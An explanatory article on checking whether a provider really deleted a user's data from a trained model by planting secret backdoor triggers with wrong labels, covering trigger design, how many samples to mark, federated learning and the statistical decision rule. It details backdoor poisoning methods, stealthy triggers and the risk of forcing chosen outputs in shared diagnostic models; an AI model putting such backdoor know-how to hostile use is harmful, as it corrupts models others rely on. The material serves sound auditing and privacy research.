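# Verifying machine unlearning with injected backdoors: how the test works and how far it can be trusted

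## What the test is for and how it works

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never trained it on certain data. A person who asks a company to do this usually can't see whether it did. Backdoor verification lets that person test this from outside the company. Before handing over their data, they add a small secret pattern to some of the samples and give those samples a wrong label, so that a model trained on the data learns to answer with that label wherever the pattern appears. After the company reports the deletion, the person checks whether the model still responds to the pattern with the wrong label.

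David Sommer of ETH Zürich and Liwei Song, Sameer Wagh and Prateek Mittal of Princeton University proposed the test in March 2020, in the preprint *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*. Their extended version, *Athena*, published in 2022, adds a sixth data set and evaluates the test against two more defences.

The provider is the party that trains and serves the model and receives the deletion request. The forget set is the training data that the request covers. The verifier is the data owner, or someone acting for them, who checks whether the provider carried out the request. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, treats the data owner and the verifier as separate roles but notes that one person may fill both, while an institution may prefer to use an independent auditor as the verifier.

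### Why deleting the record is not enough

A training record sits in a file, and the provider can delete the file. The model is a separate object, a long list of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted so that inputs lead to the right outputs. The adjustment goes in small steps. At step $t$ the training program takes a batch of samples $B_t$, works out the direction $g$ in which the error on that batch grows fastest, and moves the weights $w$ a little the other way:

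$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g(w_t, B_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. A photograph in the tenth batch shifts the weights, and every later step starts from the shifted weights. After thousands of steps, the photograph's contribution is spread across all the weights and mixed with the contributions of other training examples, so there is no separate number to subtract. With an average of people's heights, by contrast, anyone who knows the total can subtract one person's height and get the exact average for the rest. Some simple learning methods also depend on their data only through a few such sums, and Xue and colleagues describe an early unlearning technique that uses this property.

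A face-recognition service that erases a customer's stored pictures still runs a model trained on them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, wrote in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The data's mathematical form there looks nothing like the original, the board wrote, but someone may still be able to extract it.

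Privacy law prompts many deletion requests. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges organisations to erase a person's data without undue delay on certain grounds. The exceptions, listed in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), include freedom of expression and legal claims. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives consumers a right to have a business delete what it has collected from them (Greenberg Traurig, *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*). It is less clear how far such rights apply to a model. California has amended its law to say that AI systems can contain personal information, but *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, by Francis, Do and Gray, finds that the amendment leaves open whether this covers the model itself or only its outputs.

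### Two ways to unlearn

Exact unlearning means retraining all or part of the model without the forget set. Retraining the whole model is the obvious method, but it takes a lot of computation. A provider that has planned ahead can retrain less. In a scheme called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Xue and colleagues describe, the provider splits the training data into separate portions, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. When someone requests a deletion, the provider retrains only the small model whose portion held the data.

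Training starts from random weights and takes the samples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Xue and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning in terms of probability distributions. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data and $D_f$ the forget set, the new model must follow the same distribution as the models that $A$ produces from the remaining data, $D \setminus D_f$. A verifier learns little from seeing that the model has changed since the request, because retraining would change it even if the provider had kept the data it promised to drop.

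Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to be close to a retrained one, with less computation than retraining would take. Some methods briefly continue training with false labels on the forget set. Others reverse the training step on those samples to increase the model's error on them. A third group estimates how far the forget set moved the weights and moves them back by that amount. "Close" can refer to the weights or only to the model's behaviour on inputs related to the forget set, and a model may behave like a retrained one even if its weights are very different.

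Unlearning takes resources and can make the model less accurate, so a provider has a motive to announce a deletion and do nothing. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a verification scheme designed for this case, in which a company trains the model honestly but only pretends to unlearn.

### Why queries alone do not settle it

Most users can only send a model an input and read its answer. They can't tell whether their data has been removed by sending it back and checking the answers, because a good model also handles data correctly that it never had in training. Sommer and colleagues trained a network on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.84% of its training images correctly and 98.99% of images outside the training set. A user who submits thirty of their own digits should therefore expect about 29.95 correct answers if the images are still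 in the model and about 29.70 if they are gone, a difference too small to support an accusation.

A more refined approach, membership inference, uses the model's confidence in each answer, since models tend to be more confident about samples from their training data. Sommer and colleagues tried it as a baseline with thirty samples per user. When they set the false-alarm rate for honest providers at one in a thousand, the test missed 99.8% of cases of undeleted data on EMNIST and 94.9% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They also note that the method needs the model's confidence scores, and that stronger versions need knowledge of the model's design and a lot of computing power.

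The provider can also make a model look as if it had unlearned by using a filter to block certain outputs, which leaves the weights unchanged. Francis and colleagues report that a legislative analysis of the California amendment counted filtering as one way to comply. Language models raise a similar problem even when someone has really tried to remove the information. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, but rewording the questions and using strategic prompts changed the results.

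### What a backdoor is

Ordinary data leaves a trace too faint to detect from a model's answers. A backdoor gives the data a trace that the verifier can detect. It is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes the model give an answer somebody chose in advance whenever a certain small pattern appears in the input. The model otherwise works normally. Security researchers know backdoors as an attack, in which someone slips doctored samples into the training data to control the model later. Sommer and colleagues used a standard version of the attack on behalf of the person whose data is at stake.

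For example, suppose the verifier uses CIFAR10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, including cats and trucks. The verifier takes a picture of a cat, sets four pixels at secret, randomly chosen positions to the value 1, and changes the label from "cat" to "truck". A person would still see a cat, with four odd dots. The verifier then does the same to many other pictures, including ships and dogs, always using the same four pixels and the label "truck". The four pixels are the trigger, and "truck" is the target label.

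During training, the model has to fit these pictures along with the normal ones. The marked pictures show different things but share the four pixels, so the easiest way to reduce the error on them is to let those pixels push the answer towards "truck". Cats without the pixels are still labelled "cat", and there are far more of them, so the model has to limit this effect to pictures with the trigger. The finished model labels a clean cat "cat" and a cat with the four pixels "truck".

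The backdoors barely affect the model's accuracy for other users. In the CIFAR10 experiment, the model labelled 91.03% of clean test pictures correctly when no user had planted a backdoor, and 90.54% when one user in twenty had.

### The three phases

Before training, the verifier puts the trigger on part of their data and sends all of it to the provider, who trains on it along with everyone else's. In the main experiments of Sommer and colleagues, each participating user marked half of their samples and kept their trigger and target label secret. When the provider opens the model to queries, the verifier checks that the model has learned the trigger. They put the four pixels on pictures that were not in the training data and measure the share that the model classifies as trucks, which is called the trigger success rate. If this rate is no higher than chance, either the trigger failed or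 the provider never trained on the data, and there is nothing for the test to detect.

The verifier then asks the provider to delete all the data it sent, so the forget set contains both marked and unmarked data. The provider needs no special instructions and does not learn that this request differs from any other.

In the last phase, the verifier queries the model again with triggered pictures and checks the trigger success rate. This rate is expected to be much higher if the data is still in the model (written $p$) than if the provider has removed it (written $q$). On CIFAR10, Sommer and colleagues measured a $p$ of 95.67% and a $q$ of 7.75%. Out of thirty triggered pictures, the model should therefore label about 29 as trucks if the provider did nothing, and about two if it retrained without the data. The value of $q$ is not zero because a model with no backdoor also labels some pictures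 as trucks, sometimes correctly. It tends to be near the rate of random guessing, so it is close to a tenth for the ten digits of EMNIST and about a quarter for a set of news articles with four categories, where the trigger is made of words instead of pixels.

The verifier can estimate both $p$ and $q$ before requesting deletion. The check after training gives $p$. To estimate $q$, they can try the trigger on the model before handing over any data. If the model can't be queried yet, they can later try a different pattern that they never planted.

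If the rate stays near $p$ after the request, the verifier concludes that the provider kept the data in the model. If it falls to around $q$, the verifier takes this as a sign that the provider deleted the data. For rates in between, the verifier sets a threshold that keeps the risk of falsely accusing an honest provider small.

### What the verdict covers

A verdict applies only to the model that answers the queries. Sommer and colleagues explicitly exclude the provider's storage and other computing resources, and they consider it virtually impossible to ensure that a server keeps no copies. A provider that properly retrains the served model will pass even if it keeps the original photographs on a disk or has a second, private model trained on them. The test also cannot show whether data has been deleted from back-ups, which the EDPB listed among seven recurring problems after 32 privacy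 regulators examined how organisations handle erasure requests in 2025.

The test also can't help someone who discovers that a company collected their pictures from the web years ago, because the trigger has to be in the data before the provider gets it. Sommer and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to have a regulator prepare the test. In their example, the US Federal Trade Commission could recruit users to check on Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, by feeding it marked pictures through social media accounts and later demanding their deletion. This would test how the company treats deletion requests in general, but anyone else whose pictures it holds would have to rely on the company treating theirs the same way. Sommer and colleagues also suggest that honest providers could run the test on themselves to find faults in their own deletion process.

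The method appealed to researchers because the verifier needs only the served model's labels, and the provider does not have to help or change anything. Its reliability is disputed for two reasons. Wang and colleagues argue that the trigger may disappear while the unmarked data keeps its influence. The answers also come from the provider under audit, a weakness that Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) set out to exploit in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*.

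## Planting the trigger: choices and conditions

Before uploading anything, a verifier must choose what the trigger looks like, which wrong label to pair with it, how many samples to mark, and whether to act alone or with others. The first two choices take almost no effort. The number of marked samples largely determines whether the test works.

### The pattern and the label

Sommer and colleagues built every trigger from four small changes, adapted to the kind of data. In EMNIST, where the digits are light on a dark background, each participating user set four randomly chosen pixels to 1. FEMNIST, a related collection that groups the digits by writer, reverses the brightness, so users set the pixels to 0. A colour picture has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and Sommer and colleagues counted each value as a separate position, so a CIFAR10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 positions.

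ImageNet photographs vary in size, so Sommer and colleagues coloured four points on a transparent 32-by-32 mask and stretched it over each photograph instead of using fixed pixel positions. The stretching turned the points into spots. For text, each user picked four of the last fifteen word positions and replaced the words there with four drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

| Data set | Contents | Classes | Trigger | p | q |
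|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 4 pixels set to 1 | 95.60% | 10.98% |
| FEMNIST | digits grouped by writer | 10 | 4 pixels set to 0 | 99.98% | 8.48% |
| CIFAR10 | small colour pictures | 10 | 4 pixel values set to 1 | 95.67% | 7.75% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 1,000 | 4 spots | 93.87% | 0.08% |
| AG News | news articles | 4 | 4 of the last 15 words | 95.64% | 26.49% |
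| 20News | newsgroup messages | 20 | 4 of the last 15 words | 75.43% | 4.54% |

These are the trigger success rates with the data still in the model (p) and without it (q), when 5% of users took part and each marked half of their samples.

Random positions make the trigger hard to guess. A digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and there are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four of them. Not all of these can sit side by side in one model, because two triggers that share three of their four pixels interfere with each other. Suppose somebody wanted a list of triggers in which no two share three pixels. Each trio of pixels could then appear in only one trigger, and every trigger contains four trios, so the list could hold at most

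$$\frac{1}{4}\binom{784}{3} \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

triggers. That is plenty if one organisation hands them out. Users who choose independently can still end up with similar triggers, which is one way for the test to go wrong when nobody is cheating.

Each user also drew their target label at random. The number of available labels matters more than which one the user picks, because q stays near the rate of random guessing. It is highest for the four news categories and almost zero for the thousand kinds of object. Having fewer labels therefore narrows the gap between p and q, and the verifier can't control how many labels there are.

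### How many samples to mark

If one user in twenty takes part, marking half of each participant's samples affects only 2.5% of the training data. In the CIFAR10 experiment, each user held 120 pictures and four-fifths of them went into training, so marking half of those meant 48 marked pictures per user.

Marking a larger share of samples raises p but leaves q roughly unchanged, since q describes a model that was never trained on the trigger. On EMNIST, participating users could mark up to 90% of their samples with negligible effect on the model's accuracy for clean digits. Sommer and colleagues also raised the number of participants until every user planted a trigger. Half of all training samples then carried a label that their owner had picked at random, but accuracy on clean inputs still barely fell.

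The opposite case matters more to an individual, who will often be the only person testing a given provider. Two error rates describe how well the test works for them. The false accusation rate, α, is the probability of concluding that the provider kept the data when it had deleted it. The miss rate, β, is the probability of concluding that the provider deleted the data when it had kept it. Sommer and colleagues planted a single user's trigger in EMNIST, allowed a false accusation rate of one in a thousand, and gave the user thirty queries:

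| Marked samples | p | Expected target labels in 30 queries | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.3% | 14 or 15 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 77.5% | 23 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

An honest provider's model would return the target label about three times in thirty. A user who marks fifty digits fails to detect undeleted data about three times in a hundred, while one who marks a hundred fails about once in 24 million. A network can therefore learn a trigger from very few examples, since fifty digits are a tiny part of a collection of 280,000. Participation by other users seems to help, though. In the main EMNIST experiment, where one user in twenty took part and each marked about 112 digits, p reached 95.60%.

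The test stops working quite suddenly as the number of marked samples falls. To imitate a provider that filters out some of these samples, Sommer and colleagues removed random shares of them from CIFAR10 before training. With half removed, each user had about 24 left and p was still 80.55%. With 70% removed, about 14 were left, p fell to 25.15%, and the test missed four out of five cases of undeleted data. With about five left, p was 10.12%, no better than chance.

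A lone user of a digit-recognition service would want about a hundred marked samples, plus another thirty held back for testing. Wang and colleagues object that backdoor methods suit only large deletion requests, because they need enough marked samples to work. "Large" is an overstatement if a hundred digits are enough, but the objection holds for someone who wants a company to forget three photographs.

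### Hiding the trigger

Four white dots on a dark background are easy to spot. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey of backdoors in models that work on networks of linked items, warns that a provider who notices conspicuous triggers in uploaded data may try to stop the backdoor from forming, so it recommends triggers that alter the data as little as possible.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues designed the scheme in *Verifying in the Dark* (2024) to guard against a provider that identifies the marked samples and uses this knowledge to fake a successful deletion. Users therefore embed invisible markers, based on backdoor triggers, in their sensitive data, and later judge from the model's predictions whether the provider complied. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that the triggers are written with the least-significant-bit algorithm.

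That algorithm lets a user hide a secret pattern in the last binary digits of many pixels' brightness values. Each brightness, from 0 to 255, is stored as eight binary digits, and the last is worth only 1. Changing it turns a brightness of 200 (11001000) into 201 (11001001), a difference nobody can see. But the pattern is fragile, because a provider that compresses or resizes uploaded pictures is likely to scramble those digits unintentionally.

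Guo and colleagues combined the markers with incremental learning, in which a provider trains a model in steps rather than all at once, and added an index to speed up retraining after a deletion. They report that the scheme was efficient and effective on real-world data sets. The speed-up depends on the provider adopting their training method, which the original test did not require.

Making a trigger harder for people to see usually weakens it. In *VERIFI*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that a solid square of 5 by 5 pixels produced a strong backdoor on CIFAR10. When they shrank the square to 2 by 2 pixels, or made it 60% transparent, the model learned it less well and the drop after deletion became smaller. Wang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for marks made by setting pixels to 1. Using more pixels makes the mark easier to detect in the model but also easier to notice in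 the picture.

Software may still detect a trigger that people cannot see. *Dataset ownership verification with invisible backdoors*, which deals with the related problem of proving that a company trained on someone's data set, points out that commercial model services may run defences that disable useful marks along with hostile ones. An invisible pattern also does not hide the wrong label. A provider that reviews its training data will find an ordinary cat labelled "truck" and may drop it as a mistake. Security researchers have developed backdoors in which the marked samples keep their correct labels. Sommer and colleagues expect their test to work with these too, though they did not try it.

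Another design keeps the backdoor inactive until the deletion. In DuplexGuard, which Xue and colleagues describe in their survey, the owner pairs the data to be forgotten with a second set of samples. A model trained on both sets shows no backdoor behaviour. Once the provider removes the first set, the backdoor in the second becomes active, which indicates that the deletion took place. A provider inspecting the original model would therefore have no active backdoor to find.

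### Planting a trigger in federated learning

So far the user has handed their data to a provider. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model and keep their data on their own machines. In each round a server sends out the current model, some of the participants train it further on their own data, and each sends back only the resulting change in the weights. The server then averages the changes:

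$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w^{(i)}_{t+1} - w_t\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $w^{(i)}_{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s version after local training, and $n$ is the number of participants in that round. The server never receives the participants' data, so when a participant leaves and asks to be forgotten, the server has to remove the influence of their past updates.

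Gao and colleagues built a framework for checking whether it does. Their test has a marking step and a checking step, and the participant carries out both. In the CIFAR10 version, a hundred participants share the work, with ten taking part in each of 200 rounds. During the first 40 rounds anyone can leave without a procedure, because later training tends to overwrite what the unfinished model has learned from them. After that, leaving goes as follows:

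1. In round 110, the participant tells the server that they intend to leave. They train their local copy of the model on marked data, upload the result and report that they have finished.
2. From round 120, the server applies its unlearning method.
3. The participant keeps downloading the shared model and measures how it performs on the marked data. If the performance has changed by at least an agreed amount since the marking, they accept that the server has forgotten them. Otherwise they leave "with distrust".

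This order removes one of the main practical difficulties of the original test. *EVE* (2026), which presents another verification method, objects that users must embed their backdoors before the model is first trained, when they can hardly know which data they will later want to remove. A participant in federated learning can wait until they have decided to leave. But a trigger planted this late is weaker evidence that their contributions from earlier rounds were removed. A server that discarded only the updates since round 110 would erase the trigger and keep most of what the model had learned from the participant.

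Gao and colleagues compared the backdoor with four other markers. The first is a string of bits the participant embeds in the weights. The second is a set of slightly altered inputs that lie close to the boundary between two classes. The other two use the participant's own difficult samples. "Forgettable" samples are those on which the model's error fluctuates most from round to round. "Erroneous" samples are those the model gets wrong, such as sevens it misclassifies as twos. The participant labels these sevens "two", trains on them until the model's error on them is low, and later checks whether the error rises again.

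Verifying unlearning required some kind of marker. Gao and colleagues tried seven unlearning methods and measured accuracy, error and two other quantities on the participant's ordinary data. For five of the methods, these measurements could not reliably show that any unlearning had happened, because the other participants had contributed similar data.

The backdoor marker worked well on CIFAR10. The shared model gave the target label to 84.8% of triggered pictures before the server retrained it from scratch, and to none of them afterwards. On four sets of larger images (skin lesions, chest X-rays, faces and everyday objects), the trigger failed, and its success rate stayed close to random guessing.

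Gao and colleagues connect this failure with the high resolution of the images, but the small number of marked samples may explain it just as well. They divided each data set equally among a hundred participants and had the leaver mark 10% of their share, or 30% for CIFAR10. The leaver therefore marked about 150 pictures on CIFAR10 and 60 on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, where the backdoor worked. On the four sets of larger images, the leaver marked only between five and seventeen. The test of Sommer and colleagues broke down in the same range. They had no trouble planting triggers in high-resolution pictures from ImageNet, where each user held more than 2,600 photographs.

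Averaging makes the test even harder for a small contributor, because the other participants' updates dilute the trigger. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of participants per round from 2 to 10 and then to 20, the departing participant could measure less change on the marked data. The change was also smaller when that participant planted the trigger later, after the shared model had settled.

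The server's averaging rule matters even more. To guard against malicious participants, some servers replace the plain average with a rule that gives little or no weight to unusual updates. One such rule, Krum, selects the update closest to its neighbours, and another takes the median of each weight. An update that carries a trigger is unusual by design, and the trigger success rate before unlearning was only 6.2% under Krum and 9.8% under the median rule, which left almost nothing to measure. The erroneous samples were affected much less. After retraining, their error rose by 15.8 with plain averaging, 11.1 with Krum and 15.0 with the median.

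| Marker | Time to mark (CIFAR10) | Change in the shared model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 263.5 s | −0.53 points |
| Bits in the weights | 90.2 s | −1.64 points |
| Boundary samples | 142.1 s | −1.54 points |
| Erroneous samples | 99.6 s | −2.82 points |
| Forgettable samples | 10.3 s | −2.73 points |

Gao and colleagues recommend the erroneous samples and rank the backdoor last. The ranking is partly about security, since they moved all the markers that tamper with training to the bottom of the list. They found that the boundary samples were the weakest for detection and that the backdoor harmed the shared model's accuracy least. For a participant with a few dozen samples to mark and a server that uses plain averaging, the backdoor is still a reasonable choice.

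### What the verifier needs

The user must be able to change both the data and the labels before the provider receives them, but many services don't ask users for labels. In the Clearview AI example, the testers would get around this by spreading their marked pictures over several accounts, so that the service attaches the wrong identity to them. A service that labels its data by hand would make the marking ineffective, because its labelers would label a marked picture of a cat as a cat.

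The user also has to plan ahead, because backdoor methods cannot cover data that people have already released, as Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *TruVRF*. The test therefore suits someone who sets out to audit a company better than an ordinary customer who changes their mind about sharing data.

Sommer and colleagues put the minimum at a few tens of samples, though their own measurements support fifty rather than twenty. Users who have fewer can pool their results with others or produce extra samples for the test. The data must also be rich enough to carry a trigger. If each record has only a handful of values, changing four of them to add a trigger changes the record's meaning, and the model cannot learn the trigger without becoming less accurate on ordinary inputs.

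The user has to keep the trigger and the target label secret. A provider that knew them could recognise the test queries and answer them as a retrained model would.

### The objection to planting backdoors

The security objection is that the verifier puts a hidden fault into a model that other people rely on. Gao and colleagues consider this unacceptable in federated learning, where every participant receives the same model. Two of their data sets contain medical images. A participant who plants a trigger in a shared diagnostic model can make it return a chosen diagnosis for any scan that carries the pattern, at any hospital that uses the model. The *Machine Unlearning* survey also warns that attackers could exploit these markers.

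A backdoor planted for verification can remain in the model after the test. Gao and colleagues measured how often the trigger still worked at the end of training when a participant had left and the server had not unlearned their data. It worked on 58% of triggered inputs on MNIST, 30% on CIFAR10 and 55% on a set of spoken commands. Three unlearning methods that save computation by subtracting the participant's past updates hardly changed the figures for the two image sets. Krum and the median rule removed the threat, but they also remove the backdoor that the verifier needs for the test.

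Sommer and colleagues reply that only the person who planted a trigger knows it, so nobody else can exploit it. They add that malicious users can plant backdoors whether or not anyone uses them for verification, so the test does not increase the existing risk. The second argument is stronger, because a provider that accepts data from the public is already exposed, and forbidding verification would not keep attackers out. The first argument fails to address the risk that the planter will exploit the trigger. Honest verifiers and attackers upload the same kind of data, and the provider cannot tell them apart. A provider that sensibly screens its training data for backdoors will therefore also hinder honest verifiers.

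Sommer and colleagues propose a special "outlier" label for providers that want no working backdoors in their models. The provider adds this label to the model but never uses it for real predictions, and all triggers point to it. The model then classifies a cat image with the four-pixel trigger as "outlier" instead of "truck", so nobody can use the trigger to obtain a particular wrong answer. This requires the provider's cooperation and reveals the marked samples, since every sample that arrives with the outlier label must be part of a test. The loss of secrecy does no harm in the setting the proposal is meant for, where an honest provider wants to check its own deletion process. A user who distrusts the provider has to use an ordinary label and accept that the model will contain a working backdoor until the provider removes it.

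## Deciding from the model's answers

Once the trigger is in the model, the verifier counts how many of n triggered pictures the model labels "truck", the target label. To interpret this count, the verifier has to know how often this model gives triggered pictures the target label with the marked data in it (p) and without it (q).

### Measuring p and q

The verifier measures p with the planted trigger before requesting deletion. It measures q either with the same trigger before uploading any data, or later with a fresh trigger. It should test a fresh trigger for the same target label as the planted one, because a model may favour some classes over others. Sommer and colleagues advise measuring both rates shortly before the request, because a provider that keeps training on new data may overwrite the backdoor in the meantime.

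The choice of test pictures also affects q. A tenth of CIFAR10 pictures are trucks, and a good model labels them "truck" with or without a backdoor. A model that is 91% accurate mislabels about nine in a hundred of the other pictures. Those errors are spread across nine wrong labels, so the model should label only about one in a hundred of the other pictures "truck". A verifier who leaves real trucks out of the test can therefore expect a q of around 1% instead of nearly 8%.

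### When p is already near chance

If the trigger works no better than chance before the deletion request, the test can't show whether the provider deleted the data. Sommer and colleagues suggest trying a stealthier kind of backdoor, or sending the marked data again if the provider updates its model continuously. The user has to do this before requesting deletion.

A weak trigger may still be usable with more queries. For equal error rates, the normal approximation gives the number needed as roughly

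$$n \approx \left(z\,\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)}+\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-q}\right)^2$$

where z is 3.09 if both rates are to be one in a thousand. When Sommer and colleagues removed 70% of the marked CIFAR10 pictures, p was 25.15% and q was 9.41%. Thirty queries were too few there, but about 200 would have been enough. With 90% removed, the rates were 10.12% and 9.83%, and the formula asks for about 400,000 queries. At that point the test is useless, since nobody could measure q precisely enough to tell the two apart.

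### The decision rule

The test compares two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, H₀, the provider deleted the data, and each triggered picture receives the target label with probability q. Under the alternative, H₁, the provider kept the data, and the probability is p. If the answers are independent, the number X of target labels in n queries follows a binomial distribution,

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$$

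with r equal to q under H₀ and to p under H₁.

The verifier sets a cut-off c, accepts the deletion if X is at most c, and otherwise concludes that the provider kept the data. Raising the cut-off protects honest providers but lets more dishonest ones pass. The verifier therefore decides on the highest false accusation rate they will tolerate, α, and takes the lowest cut-off that stays within it. The miss rate β follows from that cut-off:

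$$c=\min\{k : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,q)\le k)\ge 1-\alpha\}, \qquad \beta=P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)\le c)$$

Here Bin(n, q) stands for a binomial count with n queries and probability q.

In the CIFAR10 experiment, p was 95.67% and q was 7.75%. With thirty queries, the possible cut-offs compare as follows:

| Cut-off c | False accusation rate | Miss rate β |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0070 | 8.7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 7 | 0.0016 | 6.6 × 10⁻²⁶ |
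| 8 | 0.00032 | 4.2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 9 | 0.000055 | 2.3 × 10⁻²² |
| 15 | 8.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ |

For an α of one in a thousand, eight is the lowest cut-off that qualifies. The verifier accepts the deletion if the model labels eight or fewer of the thirty pictures as trucks, and accuses the provider if it labels nine or more. Sommer and colleagues report a β of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, which differs from the value in the table only because they rounded p.

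Read literally, their Theorem 1 gives a different cut-off. It adds up the probabilities of all counts k for which P(Bin(n, q) ≤ k) is at most 1 − α. For CIFAR10 this sum stops at seven, where the cumulative probability is 0.9984, and a verifier who used seven would falsely accuse honest providers at a rate of 0.0016, above the limit. The β they report for CIFAR10 fits a cut-off of eight, so the error seems to be in the printed formula, not the results.

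Because p and q are so far apart, the verifier can set the cut-off above the lowest permitted value. If they accuse the provider only when more than half of the answers are "truck", both error rates are still below one in ten billion. The higher cut-off makes an honest provider less likely to be accused and leaves room for an error in q.

Thirty queries are also more than this trigger needs. Eight would keep both error rates below one in a thousand, with the cut-off for an accusation set at five target labels. However, adding a query can increase β. With six queries, the cut-off is three and β is 0.0015. With seven, a cut-off of three would give a false accusation rate of 0.00104, just over the limit, so the cut-off has to rise to four, which raises β to 0.0025. These jumps, described in the preprint, occur because counts are whole numbers.

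### Other ways to set the test up

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference via Backdooring*, use a similar rule to find out whether a company trained on someone's data without permission. They set q to the chance level, one divided by the number of classes, rather than measuring it. They then use a t-test, which relies on a normal approximation, and send thirty queries because they take thirty as the minimum for that approximation to hold. The exact binomial calculation doesn't require a minimum number of queries.

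At a false accusation rate of 5%, the paper's threshold for CIFAR10 is a trigger success rate of 23.3%. When a single owner marked 50 of the 50,000 training pictures, the trigger succeeded 39.6% of the time, while a model trained without the marked pictures gave the target label 9.9% of the time. At an α of one in a thousand, a rate of 39.6% would be too low for the paper's formula, which requires 13 target labels out of 30. The exact rule, with q at 10%, requires only 10.

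Using the chance level is safe as long as the real q is no higher. Sommer and colleagues measured a q of 26.49% on the AG News articles, slightly above the 25% expected with four categories. With thirty queries and an α of 0.001, a verifier who assumed 25% would set the cut-off at 15 instead of 16, and the real false accusation rate would be 0.0016.

Under both methods, the provider is presumed to have complied unless the trigger shows otherwise. A provider therefore passes whenever the evidence is weak, including when the trigger hardly worked to begin with. *EVE* instead uses the null hypothesis that the provider has not unlearned, and the user needs positive evidence to reject it. The user slightly alters the samples in the deletion request so that unlearning them makes the model misclassify certain other pictures that it previously classified correctly. If the model still labels those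 pictures correctly, the user concludes that the provider did not carry out the request.

The null hypothesis in *EVE* is that a model misclassifies these pictures no more often than random guessing would, which is 90% of the time with ten classes. With thirty queries at 95% confidence, 29 errors count as proof of unlearning under the formula, although a model with an error rate of exactly 90% would make at least 29 errors 18% of the time. This flaw matters little in practice, because a trained model that nobody has altered gets far fewer than 90% of these pictures wrong. A more serious restriction is that the method works only for approximate unlearning. A provider that honestly retrains from scratch never processes the altered samples, so the expected errors don't appear.

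### Results for a provider that ignores the request

In their main experiment, Sommer and colleagues tested the simplest kind of cheating, in which the provider keeps serving the same model. They used six data sets and four types of neural network: a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), residual networks (ResNet) and, for text, long short-term memory networks (LSTM).

Sommer and colleagues simulated deletion instead of running an unlearning method. Retraining the model once for every user who might leave would have taken too much computing power, so on five of the data sets they set aside a fifth of the users before training and treated their data as deleted. These users' triggers gave q. The remaining users supplied the training data, and their triggers gave p when tested on samples held back from training. For ImageNet, they trained on all users' data and estimated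 q with fresh triggers. The values of q therefore describe a perfect deletion, in which the model never saw the data.

In the table below, n is 30 and the tolerated α is one in a thousand. The cut-offs and actual false accusation rates follow from the published q. The last column gives accuracy on clean test inputs, first without backdoors and then with one user in twenty marking half of their samples.

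| Data set | Network | p | q | Cut-off | False accusation rate | β | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | MLP | 95.60% | 10.98% | 9 | 0.00095 | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 98.99% → 98.92% |
| FEMNIST | CNN | 99.98% | 8.48% | 8 | 0.00062 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 99.45% → 99.41% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 95.67% | 7.75% | 8 | 0.00032 | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 91.03% → 90.54% |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 93.87% | 0.08% | 1 | 0.00027 | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 76.13% → 75.54% |
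| AG News | LSTM | 95.64% | 26.49% | 16 | 0.00046 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 91.56% → 91.35% |
| 20News | LSTM | 75.43% | 4.54% | 6 | 0.00032 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 81.18% → 81.31% |

The backdoors reduce accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The cut-off depends heavily on the number of classes. On ImageNet, two target labels in thirty are enough to accuse the provider, while AG News requires seventeen. Even so, a provider that ignored a request on AG News would pass less than once in a hundred billion tests, if p and q were exactly as stated.

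The exponents can't be taken literally. Recomputing the FEMNIST result from the rounded p of 99.98% gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷⁵, about a hundred times the printed value, because a change in the third decimal place of that percentage can shift the result that far. The chance of an ordinary mistake, such as querying an old copy of the model or mixing up two trigger files, is also far higher than any of these probabilities. The table does show that thirty queries are more than enough when the model has learned the trigger and the provider has done nothing.

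### Membership inference under the same rule

Membership inference relies on the model's confidence and needs no planted trigger, so it would suit users who never prepared for a test. Sommer and colleagues applied the same calculation to it, replacing p with the share of training samples that the method correctly flags and q with the share of other samples that it wrongly flags.

| Data set | Gap between training and test accuracy | β at α = 0.001 | β at α = 0.1 |
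|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0.85 points | 0.998 | 0.849 |
| FEMNIST | 0.27 points | 0.994 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR10 | 7.95 points | 0.949 | 0.156 |
| ImageNet | 11.30 points | 0.951 | 0.353 |
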